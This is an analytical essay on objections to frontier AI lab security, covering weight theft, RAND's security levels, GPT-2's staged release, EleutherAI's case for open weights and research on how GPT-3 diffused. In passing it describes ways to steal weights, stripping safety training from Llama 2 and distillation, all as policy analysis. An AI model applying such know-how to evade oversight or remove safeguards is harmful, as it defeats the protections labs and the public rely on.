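# Objections to the AI Safety Community's Emphasis on Frontier Lab Security

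## What the campaign for AI lab security asked for

Since about 2019, the AI safety community has pressed frontier labs to protect their models from theft, especially by governments. The community is a loose mix of researchers, charitable funders and lab employees who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models of the day, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The request has drawn steady objections from people who agree on little else, even though it sounds uncontroversial.

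### Weights, and what a thief gets

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. To train the model, a company feeds it an enormous body of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's predictions are good. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model. Training a model and running it, which is called inference, both take computing power, or compute. A lab pays a very large sum up front for training compute, and a small amount for inference compute each time the model answers a request.

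Labs keep their weights mainly in data centres, though some copies are still on researchers' own laptops, according to *Security*, a talk from the research group FAR.AI. Customers never get the weights themselves, but send requests through an API, an interface to a model that stays on the company's computers. The lab can't lock the weights away, because they are in use all day. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) counted five settings in which a lab has to guard them: training, research on the trained model, use by the lab's own staff, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises.

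Stealing model weights differs from stealing industrial plans. Chinese state hackers took many of the designs for the F-35 fighter, on which the United States had spent more than $50 billion, and China used them to help build a similar aircraft. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, presents the theft as a warning about long supply chains, but the case also shows how much work remains after a design is stolen, since the thief still needs factories, engines and engineers. Weights are the finished product. A copy works as well as the original, and because the original stays in place, the owner may never notice the theft. The thief still needs hardware to run the model and people who know how to set it up. One of the main disputes is how much of an obstacle these requirements pose.

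### The case for extraordinary security

Two staff members of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, made an early version of the argument. In *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019) predicted that well-equipped attackers, including states, would try to steal from leading AI projects. They argued that successful theft would make a malicious or careless group more likely to deploy the most powerful AI first. It would also destabilise any race between developers, leading them to rush and skimp on safety research and testing. The post was mostly a recruiting notice. Open Philanthropy had been looking for a full-time security expert since February 2018 but had not found one, in a market where good candidates could earn six or seven figures elsewhere.

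The fuller statement appeared on 2 May 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers. It was by Jeffrey Ladish, then on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher. Most of the later objections are to some step in their reasoning.

Ladish and Heim think that, of all the technologies humans might develop, artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) is the most likely to cause human extinction. They write that experts disagree about how to build it safely but tend to agree that whoever builds it should be extremely cautious. It therefore matters a great deal who builds it.

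Ladish and Heim give three reasons why states will want the labs' technology too: AI may soon bring military advantages, the labs hold commercially valuable property, and the idea that advanced AI could decide the balance of power was already public, where any intelligence agency could read about it. They add that state interest depends on whether governments believe AI is strategic, since a government that doesn't has little reason to target the labs. As a precedent, they cite a Chinese hacking effort from 2011 to 2013 against more than a hundred American drone companies. This step of the argument was partly a forecast in 2022, and it has held up well. By November 2026, the labs were recruiting from American intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

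Campaigners also claim that AI labs are easy to steal from. A lab has an enormous attack surface, the security term for all the places where an intruder could get in. The paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some degree of access. The core of the Linux operating system alone has more than 20 million lines of code, and a lab relies on much other software and hardware that it did not make. An attacker can also get in by tricking an employee or a help desk. Ladish and Heim think a lab can hold off ordinary criminals with effort, but that holding off a capable state is extremely difficult. They cite Pegasus, spyware that took over iPhones without the owner tapping anything, and, as an example of what less capable attackers can do, the 2020 hijacking of prominent Twitter accounts, probably by teenagers.

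The last step in the argument is that theft creates a catastrophic risk. On this view, theft moves powerful AI from cautious developers to incautious ones. It also puts every developer under more pressure, because a developer can't rely on its lead to give it time for care if a rival can steal that lead. The post gives many examples of break-ins but none of a stolen model doing harm. That is unsurprising for 2022, but it means this step rests on argument alone, and some readers doubted from the start that much of the important research spread through espionage. Ladish later gave a better reason for this step, based on which actors would be willing to steal a model. A government that feels far enough behind to rob a lab is unlikely to carry out that lab's safety plans. The model's safety training wouldn't restrain that government either. Ladish's research group had removed the safety training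 from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars.

Ladish and Heim concluded that safe development needs an extraordinary security effort, and that the effort should start early because security is hard to add later. Their immediate requests were for mundane measures such as prompt software updates, strong authentication, staff training and background checks. They wanted the labs' suppliers to take security just as seriously, and even governance researchers, who might hold information a state would want. Ladish called it an open question whether any lab could ultimately keep out a determined great power, and one worth testing because so many plans for safe AI depend on the answer.

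Others in the community asked for more. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, said in an interview excerpted in *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that if governments ever licensed frontier training, information security was the condition Karnofsky would attach. Karnofsky added that governments should arguably already treat all such models as top-secret material. Karnofsky disagreed with those who thought security against China was hopeless, arguing that even imperfect security forces a thief to spend more, risk more and wait longer, and that a delay of a few months could be valuable if the lab has a better system by then. 80,000 Hours had made information security one of its priority career paths in April 2023, as its *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023) explains.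 Anthropic's security team grew from two part-timers in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024.

### RAND's reasons and its five levels

In May 2024 RAND gave the campaign something security engineers could work from. Its team interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including phishing, bribery and armed break-ins. The team gave protecting weights priority over protecting anything else a lab owns. Its first reason was that a lab uses compute, data and accumulated know-how to produce the weights, and a thief gets the result without supplying any of them.

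Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the study, gave estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Nevo, 2024). By contrast, he put the cost of having a model process a thousand tokens, or about 750 words, at less than half a cent. These figures date from 2024, and the labs have long since surpassed those models. Nevo also said that a lab can monitor what customers ask through the API and train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief who runs the model privately avoids the monitoring and can train the refusals away.

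The second reason was practical, since weights are easier to defend than most of what surrounds them. Moving a file of several terabytes out of a building takes time, and someone may notice. Most people who use the weights also don't need to read the whole file. But an engineer can remember a model's architecture, the plan of its structure. So RAND's emphasis on weights partly reflects where security is likely to work, which isn't necessarily where a loss would do the most harm.

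RAND then sorted defences into five security levels by the attackers they should stop. Level 1 should hold against amateurs, level 2 against professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 against criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 should stop most of the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority.

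The scale does not specify which level a given model needs, and RAND's experts disagreed sharply about its upper end. Some thought level 3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought nothing would much slow a top-priority state operation. RAND judged level 5 impossible at the time. It would require protecting weights with eight independent layers of security and keeping them on networks cut off from the outside world except where customers were using the model.

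Estimates of the labs' security have barely changed. Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most labs were between levels 2 and 3. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a reasonable complaint about their precision, but the general finding stands, since Anthropic had itself conceded in its August 2026 risk report that its safeguards did not cover state attackers using previously unknown software flaws. The claim that a capable state could steal from a frontier lab is the best-supported step in the 2022 argument.

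### Information security, closed release and secrecy

Much of the quarrel over lab security runs together three things that a lab can do separately.

Information security means protecting information and systems from unauthorised access, use, disclosure or change. EA Forum's *Information security* gives the usual three aims of keeping information confidential, intact and available. The campaign has focused almost entirely on confidentiality. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added measures to stop non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights. This is information security in the sense the campaign intended. Anthropic listed these measures separately from those against customers who try to talk the model into giving dangerous help.

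Closed release means selling or offering the use of a model while keeping its weights unpublished. In an October 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said that it shared the weights of its most capable models only with its partner Microsoft, and that outsiders used those models through the API. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. A company can practise closed release and still have terrible security, but securing weights makes sense only under closed release because, as RAND points out, nobody gains anything by guarding a file that is already public. A lab that keeps its weights closed can still give selected outsiders controlled ways to study a model, an arrangement called structured access.

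Secrecy means not telling outsiders that a model exists, what it can do, how the lab made it or what risks it carries. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had built a model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company had no plans to release this "Model 2", The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported. Anthropic thus ended the secrecy about the model's existence without publishing its weights or letting outsiders use them.

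Information security is easy to separate from secrecy for model weights, since a lab can lock up the file and still tell the world what the model does. The two are much harder to separate for algorithmic secrets, the unpublished know-how about training or running models well, because there is no single file to lock. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away, so protecting them means that researchers stop talking about their methods.

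Securing a model's weights does not stop every form of diffusion, the spread of a model or of the means to make one. Rivals may publish or independently replicate what a lab has kept secret. They may also use distillation, training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its ability without access to its weights. In September 2026, American security agencies warned that Chinese companies were doing this to American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

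### Four objections

Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, once guessed that most people would consider strong cybersecurity at frontier labs good or at worst neutral. His guest, Tantum Collins, saw potential for a broad coalition. People still raised objections, each of which contradicts a claim that the case for security depends on.

Some researchers objected that closed models keep outsiders from finding and fixing dangers. They rejected the unstated premise that a lab can make its model safe by itself so long as nobody steals it. Sceptics about theft denied that it would put powerful AI into new hands, because weights are worth little to a thief without the compute and talent to exploit them. Critics of the companies argued that security gave a few firms a respectable reason to develop AI in secret, and denied that the firms now holding the weights were the careful ones. Opponents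 of the race narrative, which treats AI development as a contest between nations that one side must win, objected that talk of foreign spies reinforces it, so that lab security intensifies the competition Ladish and Heim expected it to ease.

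## 2019 to 2021: The objection that closed models block outside safety research

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several coherent paragraphs, but declined to publish the full model. AI researchers normally put a trained model online along with the paper describing it, so that others could check the results and build on them. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It released the paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights), and the training code and data.

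OpenAI worried about how strangers would use a model they could freely download. The announcement contains nothing about theft, so this was closed release rather than information security. OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the matter. Over the next nine months it published larger and larger versions, a practice it called staged release, ending with the full model in November 2019.

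### The dispute over GPT-2

In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024), OpenAI's former policy director, recalled how unpopular the decision to withhold the model was. Some people saw it as odd marketing and others as a betrayal of academic norms. The better critics accepted that people might misuse the model but argued that withholding it was the wrong response.

In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang distinguished technologies that destroy from technologies that deceive. Governments have to restrict uranium because knowing about atom bombs doesn't protect anyone from them, but a deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible. Zhang argued that Photoshop has done little damage to society because everyone has heard of it, and that the public would likewise be safer if it saw what GPT-2 could do. Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient's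 *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019) that the comparison fails for text, because people make claims in words and usually use pictures to support them. Zelikman worried most about astroturfing, or faking grassroots support, where readers who know that machines can write online comments still can't tell which comments are machine-written.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had helped develop the methods behind models like GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), he estimated that copying the model would cost about $100,000. A foreign government running a disinformation campaign could easily pay that, while the small organisations that might build defences could not. But a delay of a couple of months would let people prepare, much as security researchers warn a software maker about a flaw before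 they publish it. Howard could not decide which consideration was stronger.

The objection about safety research came most directly from Rowan Zellers, the lead author of Grover, a model that a Seattle team built to write fake news in order to learn how to detect it. Zellers thought withholding such models was the biggest danger, since researchers who couldn't study them would have no answer when an adversary built a better one. He said this to Toby Shevlane, an Oxford doctoral student who did 42 interviews about how AI researchers share their work. Shevlane recounts in *The Artefacts of Intelligence* that Zellers at first held back the largest Grover model from the public but sent it to researchers who emailed him.

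The strongest argument for withholding GPT-2 concerned later models more than GPT-2 itself. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the field had to start changing its publication habits while doing so still looked like a joke, or it wouldn't be ready when the stakes were high. This argument persuaded Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate in Germany. In June 2019 Leahy announced that he had reproduced the full model, using about $43,000 worth of free computing from Google, and that he would publish it unless someone changed his mind. Clark called him and described how propagandists might use the model, which swayed him a little. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, told him that the direct harm would probably be small, and that it mattered more whether a lab could take its time without being ridiculed. Leahy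 immediately decided not to release the model.

In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published a model the same size as the full GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that they wanted others to build on the model and improve it, and pointed out that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being hard to copy. One of the students told Shevlane that a patient person could have done it for under $10,000. The software company Salesforce followed in September with a slightly larger model. Shevlane estimates that OpenAI's policy made a malicious user wait four to seven months longer to download something like GPT-2.

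It is hard to say what the delay achieved, because OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse when it published the full model in November. Clark later concluded that every misuse on the list did eventually happen, but mostly with much better models and after simple interfaces had made them easy to use. Clark also suspects that withholding GPT-2 led people to make more copies of it, because they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. In March 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with outsized caution because it then expected powerful AI to arrive in one sudden leap. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage, who had taken part in the original discussions, publicly disputed this. Brundage said that the release was gradual, with lessons shared at every step, and that none of it rested on expecting a leap. The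 2019 announcement supports Brundage, because in it OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

### GPT-3 behind an API

OpenAI released GPT-3, GPT-2's much more capable successor, only as a paid service. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of the model itself. Sales would pay for its research, and few others could afford to run such large models anyway. The company could also cut off customers who misused the API, but it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

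According to Shevlane's interviews, the research team behind GPT-3 first leaned towards something closer to secrecy. It delayed the paper, filled it with analysis of the model's weaknesses, and planned not to publish the model. OpenAI created the API because it needed income, and the API let far more people test GPT-3 than OpenAI could have employed. The API was therefore more open than the researchers had planned, although it was more closed than the field was used to.

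The API was good enough for studying what GPT-3 wrote, including its biases, but much less useful for studying how the model worked. Shevlane lists what outsiders lacked. They couldn't see the weights or the activations, which are the signals that pass between a model's layers as it processes a text. They couldn't change part of the model to test what that part did, or compare versions from different stages of training. OpenAI kept the training data private, so they couldn't tell whether a clever answer was new or copied from the internet. Limits on how many requests a researcher could send restricted even ordinary experiments.

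OpenAI had a programme for academics, but by September 2020 it had admitted very few of its tens of thousands of applicants. The programme gave priority to work on fairness and representation, which are reasonable subjects, but the company under study was choosing them.

### EleutherAI's argument, step by step

In July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started a chat server for people who wanted to build their own GPT-3 and publish it. The group called itself EleutherAI. Many of its volunteers worried about catastrophe from AI. In *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, EleutherAI accepted the safety community's fears and argued that they were a reason to publish.

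EleutherAI thought that the first transformative AI might be just a scaled-up version of existing language models. If so, researchers should study those models while they were still harmless, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, requires access to the weights. Small models were not enough, because some abilities appear only at larger sizes. GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a disaster, so EleutherAI was confident that a model of that size was safe to release.

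The technical claim is right. Leahy gave Shevlane an example from EleutherAI's work on its own models. The researchers trained a small program on the activations from one layer at a time to judge, for instance, whether a text was funny or rude. The judgements improved with each deeper layer until the last, where they collapsed. Leahy concluded that the second-to-last layer holds the most information about meaning, and that the model discards much of it just before producing a word. Nobody could have found this through the GPT-3 API, which gave no access to the layers.

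But the example shows only that researchers need access to the weights, not that everyone should have them. OpenAI had already shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with selected partners during the staged release. One of them, a centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute, modified GPT-2 by training it further on the writings of four ideological camps, from white supremacists to anarchists, and found that the resulting models could produce propaganda for each. The drawback of such partnerships is that the lab picks the partners, and may not pick the people most likely to embarrass it. Publishing the weights removes the need for permission, and I think that is the stronger form of EleutherAI's point.

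EleutherAI released GPT-J, with six billion parameters, in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in early 2022. In 2023 it added Pythia, a set of models released with copies saved throughout training and a record of the order of their training data, neither of which GPT-3's users ever had. EleutherAI counts more than 100 million downloads of its models and more than 200 papers from its own research, but these totals cover much besides safety. In 2022 the group had still not published its interpretability work, according to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022).

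EleutherAI claimed that more than 99% of the harm from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because it showed that anyone with enough money could get such a model by scaling up a known design. EleutherAI added that the worst 1% of dangerous actors would probably cause more than 99% of the damage and could pay for their own models.

Neither percentage comes from a calculation. The general idea is plausible for governments, and even Zelikman, who wanted GPT-2 withheld, conceded that the actors with the most to gain could build their own. It is weaker for everyone else. Extremist groups and petty fraudsters may be dangerous without being rich, and Clark observed that misuse spread once the tools became easy to use, which suggests that a published paper was not enough for them. Knowing that something is possible also still leaves a lot of work. Leahy's GPT-2 copy used at least as much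 hardware as OpenAI's original, but he reported in an *Addendum* to his announcement that it was far worse. On one standard test of next-word prediction, where a lower score is better, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and the copy scored 109.

The claim that the paper did nearly all the harm is meant as an argument against closed release, but it also supports an even more closed policy. If it is true, OpenAI's mistake was publishing the paper, and the remedy next time is to keep such research secret.

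EleutherAI cited OpenAI's own estimate that it was at best about six months ahead of anyone replicating its work, and listed six comparable projects, including the Chinese models PanGu-α and Wudao 2.0. That estimate roughly matches Shevlane's figure for GPT-2. But when GPT-NeoX-20B came out, more than a year and a half after GPT-3, it was the largest English language model that the public could download, and EleutherAI described its models as far behind the frontier. Closed release therefore did little to hold back large companies and states, but it kept models like GPT-3 from ordinary users for much longer than six months.

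**A paid API resembles security theatre, a visible precaution that makes nobody safer.** EleutherAI wrote that large companies can put a model behind a commercial API at almost no cost and then claim to have contributed to safety, while cheap troll farms and social media algorithms go on doing more harm.

The suspicion about motives has some support. OpenAI listed revenue first among its reasons for the API. In October 2022 its chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed the board about publishing a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that could run on a home computer. He wanted to do it before a competitor did, and wrote that it would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funded. Willison (2026) quotes the email, which came out in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*. By then OpenAI may well have thought a GPT-3-level model harmless, so the email doesn't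 prove that its earlier caution was fake, but it does show that the company also considered publication as a way to hurt competitors. Still, a precaution can work even if the company profits from it. OpenAI reviewed applications before they went live and could shut them down afterwards, so it could limit misuse, at least by customers who had no other model to turn to.

EleutherAI also said it would not publish a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what it might do. Its argument for release therefore covers only models whose abilities others already have. It doesn't help decide how to handle a frontier lab's newest model, which is the one thieves want most.

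### Release also helps people who ignore safety

The main reply from within the safety community was that published models speed up AI development in general. A commenter on a forum post by Hobbhahn and Räuker argued that access that helps researchers who care about safety also helps those who don't. In the post, Hobbhahn and Räuker estimated from a search of 2021 papers that about one AI paper in a hundred focused on safety.

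That ratio exaggerates the problem, since the large labs already had better models and gained little from GPT-J. EleutherAI similarly argued that its contribution to capabilities was very small and that safety research with any chance of applying to advanced AI probably needed large models. But it did have some effect. Phang and colleagues report that many groups building language models had come to use EleutherAI's training data and testing software. Nobody has measured whether the safety research achieved enough to justify the acceleration.

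Leahy went on to run Conjecture, an AI alignment company that does not publish its models by default. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* sets strict rules for risky findings, on the grounds that a leak could be catastrophic and that each additional person who knows something makes it more likely to spread. Critics said Leahy had gone from one extreme to the other. He denied it, pointing out that EleutherAI had always weighed each release and had kept some discoveries private. The record mostly supports him, given the limit that EleutherAI set in its original argument. But the default did change, since EleutherAI held discussions in public unless someone saw a reason not to, while Conjecture keeps its work private unless someone decides to publish it. Leahy explained that information can't be taken back once it is released, and that a volunteer group working in public has little control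 over what gets out.

### How far the objection reaches protection against theft

This dispute was entirely about what OpenAI chose to share. Better security would not have made GPT-3 any harder to study, and only researchers willing to use a stolen copy would have benefited from weaker security. Through structured access, a lab can let outsiders examine a model's activations or earlier versions while keeping its weights secure. EleutherAI's limit even implies a need for security, because refusing to publish a dangerous model achieves little if someone can steal it.

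Protecting models from theft and supporting outside safety research conflict over how much access outsiders get. Shevlane found that OpenAI limited researchers' requests partly to prevent distillation, so protection against copying held back legitimate research. Giving weights to trusted partners creates more places to steal them from. Zellers vetted people who asked for Grover by searching for their names on Google, which would not have stopped an intelligence agency. Shevlane suggested that labs could relax the limits for researchers who had earned their trust, or get better at spotting misuse. Both take staff and money, and a lab in a hurry may find it easier to refuse access.

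EleutherAI's claim about replication bears more directly on theft. If a well-funded rival can build an equivalent model in six months, then stealing one saves about six months and the cost of training. Shevlane estimates that the computing for GPT-2 cost $25,000 to $50,000, so a thief would have saved little money. The estimated cost for GPT-4, four years later, was about $78 million.

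## 2022 to early 2023: The objection that theft matters little without compute and talent

In May 2022, *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (Ladish and Heim, 2022) called for an extraordinary effort to protect models larger than GPT-2. The post started a debate on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites popular with people who worry about AI catastrophe. Commenters largely agreed that a capable state could steal models from a lab, but some doubted that the theft would change much.

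### Whether there was anything to steal

One LessWrong commenter agreed that keeping out state hackers was extremely hard, but thought it hardly mattered, because very little of the research that advances AI spreads through espionage. On the EA Forum, another commenter asked which secrets were worth keeping, arguing that labs described most of their methods in detailed papers and put code online, and that outsiders soon reverse-engineered the rest. The commenter cited GPT-3 and OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2, which both already had good open-source imitations.

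Ladish agreed that the leading labs published a lot of their research, but he thought this was slowly changing. He saw OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 as a big step, and expected labs to publish less as their models grew more powerful and the ways to misuse them became more obvious. He thought many labs in 2022 were irresponsible about what they published.

Ladish's answer concedes a good deal to the objection, which accurately described how research spread at the time. A rival does not need to steal methods that labs explain in public. Theft becomes the main way to get them only after labs have adopted closed release and a fair amount of secrecy, and in 2022 Ladish was still predicting that they would.

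But the LessWrong commenter later made an exception for misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, writing that these should obviously not leak. Even this sceptic therefore accepted that a finished model could be dangerous if it leaked. A thief who steals research findings still has to build a model, but one who steals weights can use the model straight away, without understanding how it was built. Ladish and Heim worried about both kinds of theft. They wrote mostly about rivals who would steal to get ahead in developing AI, but also suggested that China, which had aimed automated propaganda at Taiwan's 2018 elections, might want a model like GPT-3 for the same purpose.

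Other readers thought theft mattered but doubted that labs could prevent it. One expected the best-equipped states to get at least the source code, by turning employees or tampering with suppliers, and concluded that treaties or mutual deterrence would have to restrain them. This reader also pointed out that espionage can sometimes reduce the danger. A developer has less reason to cut corners if its spies report that the competition is far behind, and governments could use spies to check whether others were complying with an agreement. Both benefits come from learning what a rival has, which doesn't require copying any weights. The reader still expected better security to do more good than harm. Another reader doubted that even the biggest technology companies could stop a determined great power. Ladish regarded that as an open question.

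If theft gains a rival little, the drawbacks of preventing it matter more. A LessWrong commenter who had worked at two of the largest technology companies said that real protection against states would require a lab to design and make its own hardware, write its own software and prove mathematically that it worked as intended. Each change to a system would need the consent of more people than the largest number of spies the lab might have on its staff. The commenter had little hope of this happening, because security costs money and usually slows a company down, and unsafe AI would advance faster in the meantime.

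Another reader wondered whether fear of theft was already discouraging companies from training billion-dollar models. Someone answered that film studios and software companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on files that are just as easy to copy, so the fear was probably not the deciding factor.

### How GPT-3 spread

The claim about reverse-engineering could be checked by 2022, because other developers had had two years to copy GPT-3. In a series of posts for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier traced what those developers had managed and what had stopped them. *Implications of large language model diffusion for AI governance* (Cottier, 2022) draws policy conclusions from that research.

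*Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, part of the same series, defines a GPT-3-like model as one that predicts text and was trained with at least 10²³ arithmetic operations and a suitable amount of data. OpenAI used about three times as many operations to train GPT-3. The threshold is only a rough measure of ability, because a developer can waste compute. Cottier found 13 such models by September 2022. He also studied nine language models in depth, including two below the threshold, by reading their papers and questioning people who had trained large models.

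He gave most of his estimates as a best guess with a range that he was 90% sure contained the true value. Many of the ranges are very wide and rest on his own judgement or on one expert's remark. His ranking of the obstacles is therefore more reliable than any of his dollar figures.

Cottier knew of no case in which anyone had stolen or leaked a GPT-3-like model. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nova DasSarma, who worked on security at Anthropic, could not recall a theft of any machine-learning model. Ladish could think of only one example, an exercise in which Microsoft's security testers had used phishing to get at a model. These accounts fit the LessWrong commenter's impression that espionage had played a small part, but they can't rule out thefts that the victims never noticed or chose not to mention.

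He found instead that other companies were building their own. Before May 2022 they had produced nine GPT-3-like models, most of them larger than GPT-3 or different in some other way, and no company had made its weights widely available. DeepMind was the fastest, finishing a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. In May 2022 Meta announced OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Two months later BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, published BLOOM, a model of similar size that anyone could download.

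The first company that openly set out to copy GPT-3 took 23 months, and its model, OPT-175B, was a poor copy. Cottier had counted OPT-175B as equal to GPT-3 because it scored only about two percentage points lower on average across 14 standard tests. Readers told him that people who used both models found OPT-175B much worse than its scores suggested. He accepted this in January 2023 and said that if he were starting again, he would probably not call it a successful replication.

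The EA Forum reader therefore overestimated how quickly outsiders had reverse-engineered GPT-3, but was right about image generators. When someone asked Cottier why systems comparable to DALL-E 2 had spread so much faster, he pointed to cost. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator with public weights, needed about a sixth of the compute that went into GPT-3, and its developers had newer chips that did about six times as much work per dollar, so it was roughly 36 times cheaper to train. OpenAI had described GPT-3's design in a public paper, and others were held back from copying it mainly by the cost of training.

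### Why other developers couldn't build their own

Cottier ranked access to compute as the biggest obstacle. He estimated that compute accounted for 87% of a project's spending on compute and salaries, with a range from 64% to 98%. EleutherAI had to settle for a much smaller model because it could not get enough chips, even though CoreWeave, a cloud company, lent it hardware for free. Sid Black of EleutherAI thought there was a 40 to 50% chance that the group's members had the skill to finish the job with enough compute. Cottier thought that was overconfident because the members had never faced the problems that appear at full scale, but he still put the chance above 20%.

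This barrier fell over time. By his estimate, OpenAI spent about $12 million on the final training run for GPT-3 and $49 million on compute for the whole project, including experiments and failed attempts. Two years later, Meta spent less on OPT-175B, about $1.7 million and $6 million respectively, mainly because it had better chips.

The second obstacle was expertise, particularly finding engineers who could split a training run across hundreds of chips and work out why it was failing. A researcher at an AI safety lab told Cottier that universities struggled to hire such people because the work differs from what doctoral students specialize in and brings little academic credit. Skill and money could partly replace each other. Cottier thought one of the best labs could have matched GPT-3 by May 2022 with $2 million of compute, whereas four people with two years of relevant experience between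 them would have needed about $10 million.

A hacker can copy code, data, weights and hyperparameters from a server, but not a data centre or an experienced team. Hyperparameters are the numbers a developer chooses before training, such as how strongly to adjust the model's weights at each step. Cottier also estimated how much some of what can be copied was worth to other developers.

| What other developers learned or lacked | Who it affected | Estimated effect on the project | 90% range |
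|---|---|---|---|
| The knowledge that GPT-3 existed | DeepMind and Google | 6 months faster | 1 to 18 months |
| GPT-3's training code, if OpenAI had published it | EleutherAI | 2 months faster | 1 to 6 months |
| GPT-3's training code, if OpenAI had published it | Meta | 2 weeks faster | 1 to 6 weeks |
| A large enough dataset and the code to prepare it | EleutherAI | 4 weeks slower without them | 1 to 10 weeks |
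| GPT-3's hyperparameters, which OpenAI did publish | EleutherAI | 2 weeks faster | 0 to 6 weeks |

Knowing the hyperparameters also saved anyone copying GPT-3 about 8% of the compute, or $440,000, because finding good values takes many trial runs. That amount would be useful to a university but trivial for a state. The two estimates for the training code suggest that the files would have helped weaker developers most. The leading labs had their own code, and Cottier was 90% confident that code published after a long delay saved them no more than a month.

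The largest effect came from the news that GPT-3 worked, which anyone could learn without theft. This supports EleutherAI's argument that OpenAI gave away the most important thing when it published the paper, though not EleutherAI's figure of 99%. The estimate of this effect is also the least certain in the table. Cottier based it partly on the trend in training compute, which suggested that GPT-3 had arrived about 11 months early, and partly on what researchers told him. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind said that his colleagues had already begun to scale up language models, and that GPT-3 gave the organisation an extra push. Cottier could not tell whether that push came from the paper, from inside knowledge, or from the excitement after people posted GPT-3's answers on Twitter.

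Published research could matter more than any of the files. In March 2022 DeepMind described a better way to divide a compute budget between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Cottier calculated that a developer who followed it could match GPT-3 with about a third of the compute and a model of around 15 billion parameters instead of 175 billion. A thief could not have learned this from GPT-3's weights, because OpenAI had not trained the model that way.

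He concluded that the weights of other people's models had probably done little to speed up the development of better ones. The published copies arrived two years after GPT-3, when Google and DeepMind already had stronger models. He thought earlier publication would have changed little, because anyone training a new model would still have been short of compute and talent. He considered whether a developer could start a large model from the weights of a smaller one, but had not heard of anyone doing this to good effect.

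The first part of that conclusion is an observation, but the second is a guess, because as far as anyone knows, no rival was in the position of a successful thief, holding GPT-3's weights while it was the best language model in the world. A thief could also use a stolen model to write training text for a new one without an API's volume limits, and the cases from 2020 to 2022 don't show how much that would help. The thief would still need the chips and engineers for the next training run.

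On this evidence, a lab that wanted to slow its rivals would have done better to keep its research secret than to secure its weights. Cottier described a "diffusion cascade", in which developers publish software tools, datasets and details of their methods until outsiders have enough to rebuild a model that its owner never released. Securing the weights doesn't stop this, but delaying publication does to some degree. He estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months sooner than it did, and that DeepMind could have published its Gopher paper nine months sooner. Both delays were a form of secrecy unrelated to theft.

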